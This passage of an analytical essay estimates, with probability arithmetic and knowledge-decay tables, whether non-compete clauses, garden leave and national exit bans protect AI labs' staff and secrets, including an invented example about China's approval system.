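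People who wanted to leave may also work less well if they are made to stay. If the 60 do three-quarters of what they did before, they produce as much as 45 willing colleagues, and the second lab's threshold drops from 10.5 to 7.9 per cent.

### Why head counts mislead

The second lab in the table gains three people if hiring falls by 10 per cent, because the rule keeps 60 employees and deters 57 applicants. If each of those 57 would have been worth 1.2 of the people who stayed, the lab has instead lost the equivalent of about eight people. This could easily happen, because the applicants with the most offers are best able to avoid a lab with a non-compete clause, much as highly cited inventors in Michigan became more likely to move to states that did not enforce such clauses.

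The opposite error is also possible. A lab might accept a smaller staff if the rule kept the few people who know its most important secrets from leaving. But one person can leak a short secret, so the chance of a leak falls more slowly than the number of departures.

If a lab of 500 loses 100 people a year, the average chance of leaving is 20 per cent. If ten researchers know a secret, each with that chance of leaving, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves within a year is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. A rule that stops 60 per cent of departures cuts each person's chance of leaving to 8 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the ten leaves is still 57 per cent. If only three people know the secret, the chance is 49 per cent without the rule and 22 per cent with it.

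Telling fewer people therefore protects the secret better than the rule does. With three people and no rule, the risk is lower than with ten people and a rule. RAND likewise makes *compartmentalisation*, which means giving each person only the secrets they need, its main principle for protecting algorithms. It has a price too, since strict versions interfere with ordinary research. (Someone who leaves may also keep the secret, so these are chances of exposure rather than of an actual leak.)

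### What a delay is worth

A non-compete clause or garden leave can be useful even if everyone leaves in the end, because the rival gets older knowledge. If the value of someone's know-how to a rival halves every *h* months, the share left after a wait of *t* months is

*V* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If AI expertise loses half its value every 12 months, it retains about 71 per cent of its value after a 6-month wait and 50 per cent after a 12-month wait. If a weaver's skill took fifty years to lose half its value, it would have retained nearly 99 per cent after a 12-month wait.

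The wait can withhold only what the rival would not have learned in other ways. Let *c* be the share of her know-how that reaches the rival anyway, through papers, downloadable models, files or other people who leave. The share that a wait really withholds is then

(1 − *c*) × (1 − *V*)

Both *h* and *c* are guesses, so the table tries several values.

| Halving time | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Withheld by a 12-month wait if *c* is 40% | Withheld by a 12-month wait if *c* is 70% |
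|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 45% | 23% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 24 months | 84% | 71% | 18% | 9% |

In the middle row, the lab pays a year's salary to reduce what the rival gains from one hire by 15 to 30 per cent. That may be worth the money for someone who knows the plan for the next Gemini, but not for most of her colleagues. The formula is based on the other channels delivering their share of the knowledge immediately. If that knowledge arrives halfway through the year, the wait reduces the rival's gain by somewhat more than the table shows.

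A single halving time is also too simple, because different kinds of expertise lose value at different rates. Suppose half of a researcher's value to the rival lies in particular methods, which lose half their worth every six months, and half in judgement, which loses half its worth every five years. After one year 56 per cent of the total is left, and after two years 41 per cent. The first year removes 44 percentage points and the second only 15, because most of what remains by then is judgement. Each extra year of waiting therefore removes less value than the one before, while the salary bill and the effect on recruits keep growing.

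The lag of open-weight models provides a check on these figures. If a rival could match a lab's released models four months later without hiring anyone, hiring one of the lab's engineers saves the rival at most about four months on those models. Six months of garden leave would more than cancel that advantage, but it would not cancel the advantage of what she knows about the lab's unreleased models, which is probably what the rival most wants.

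### The same estimate for a country

The same calculation applies to a national exit ban, with emigrants in place of the people who quit and researchers who would have come or returned in place of the recruits. In an invented example, China's approval system covers 500 people, 20 of whom would otherwise emigrate each year, and stops 18 of them, about the same proportion as the closing of the Berlin border. The earlier estimate of Chinese return flows comes to about 75 people a year, so the gain disappears if the system deters 24 per cent of them, or 18 people.

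If American visa limits would have kept ten of the 20 at home anyway, the system prevents only nine departures, and deterring 12 per cent of returns would cancel that gain. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Chinese labs were not competing for the same pool of talent as the leading American ones. If the American labs are not competing for the Chinese labs' researchers either, even 20 departures may be an overestimate.

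The formula for delay applies to an exit ban only if the person has stopped doing secret work. With a halving time of 12 months, an engineer who resigned and then had to stay for two years would leave with a quarter of her original value to a rival. A five-year ban like the one on Bartik would reduce it to about 3 per cent, so the last three years would remove only another 22 percentage points. An engineer still working at DeepSeek keeps learning, so her knowledge is current whenever she leaves. To protect it, the state has to keep refusing her permission to leave for as long as she stays in the field.

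Unlike a non-compete clause, an exit ban lets domestic companies learn from each other's former staff. But it doesn't stop knowledge from leaving the country without anyone travelling, and some of China's leading labs publish their models' weights. For those labs, *c* may already be high. If so, anything the approval system retains must be mostly tacit skill and unpublished work.

Several of the inputs are unknown outside the Chinese government, including how many people the system covers and how many of them it refuses. Others are probably unknown to the government too. It cannot easily tell how many researchers abroad have decided not to return, how well the people it refuses work afterward, how fast their knowledge becomes outdated, or how much of that knowledge foreign labs have gained in other ways. Its records would not reliably show even how many departures it prevents, since some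 people who apply to attend a conference intend to come back, and some who want to emigrate never apply because they expect a refusal.
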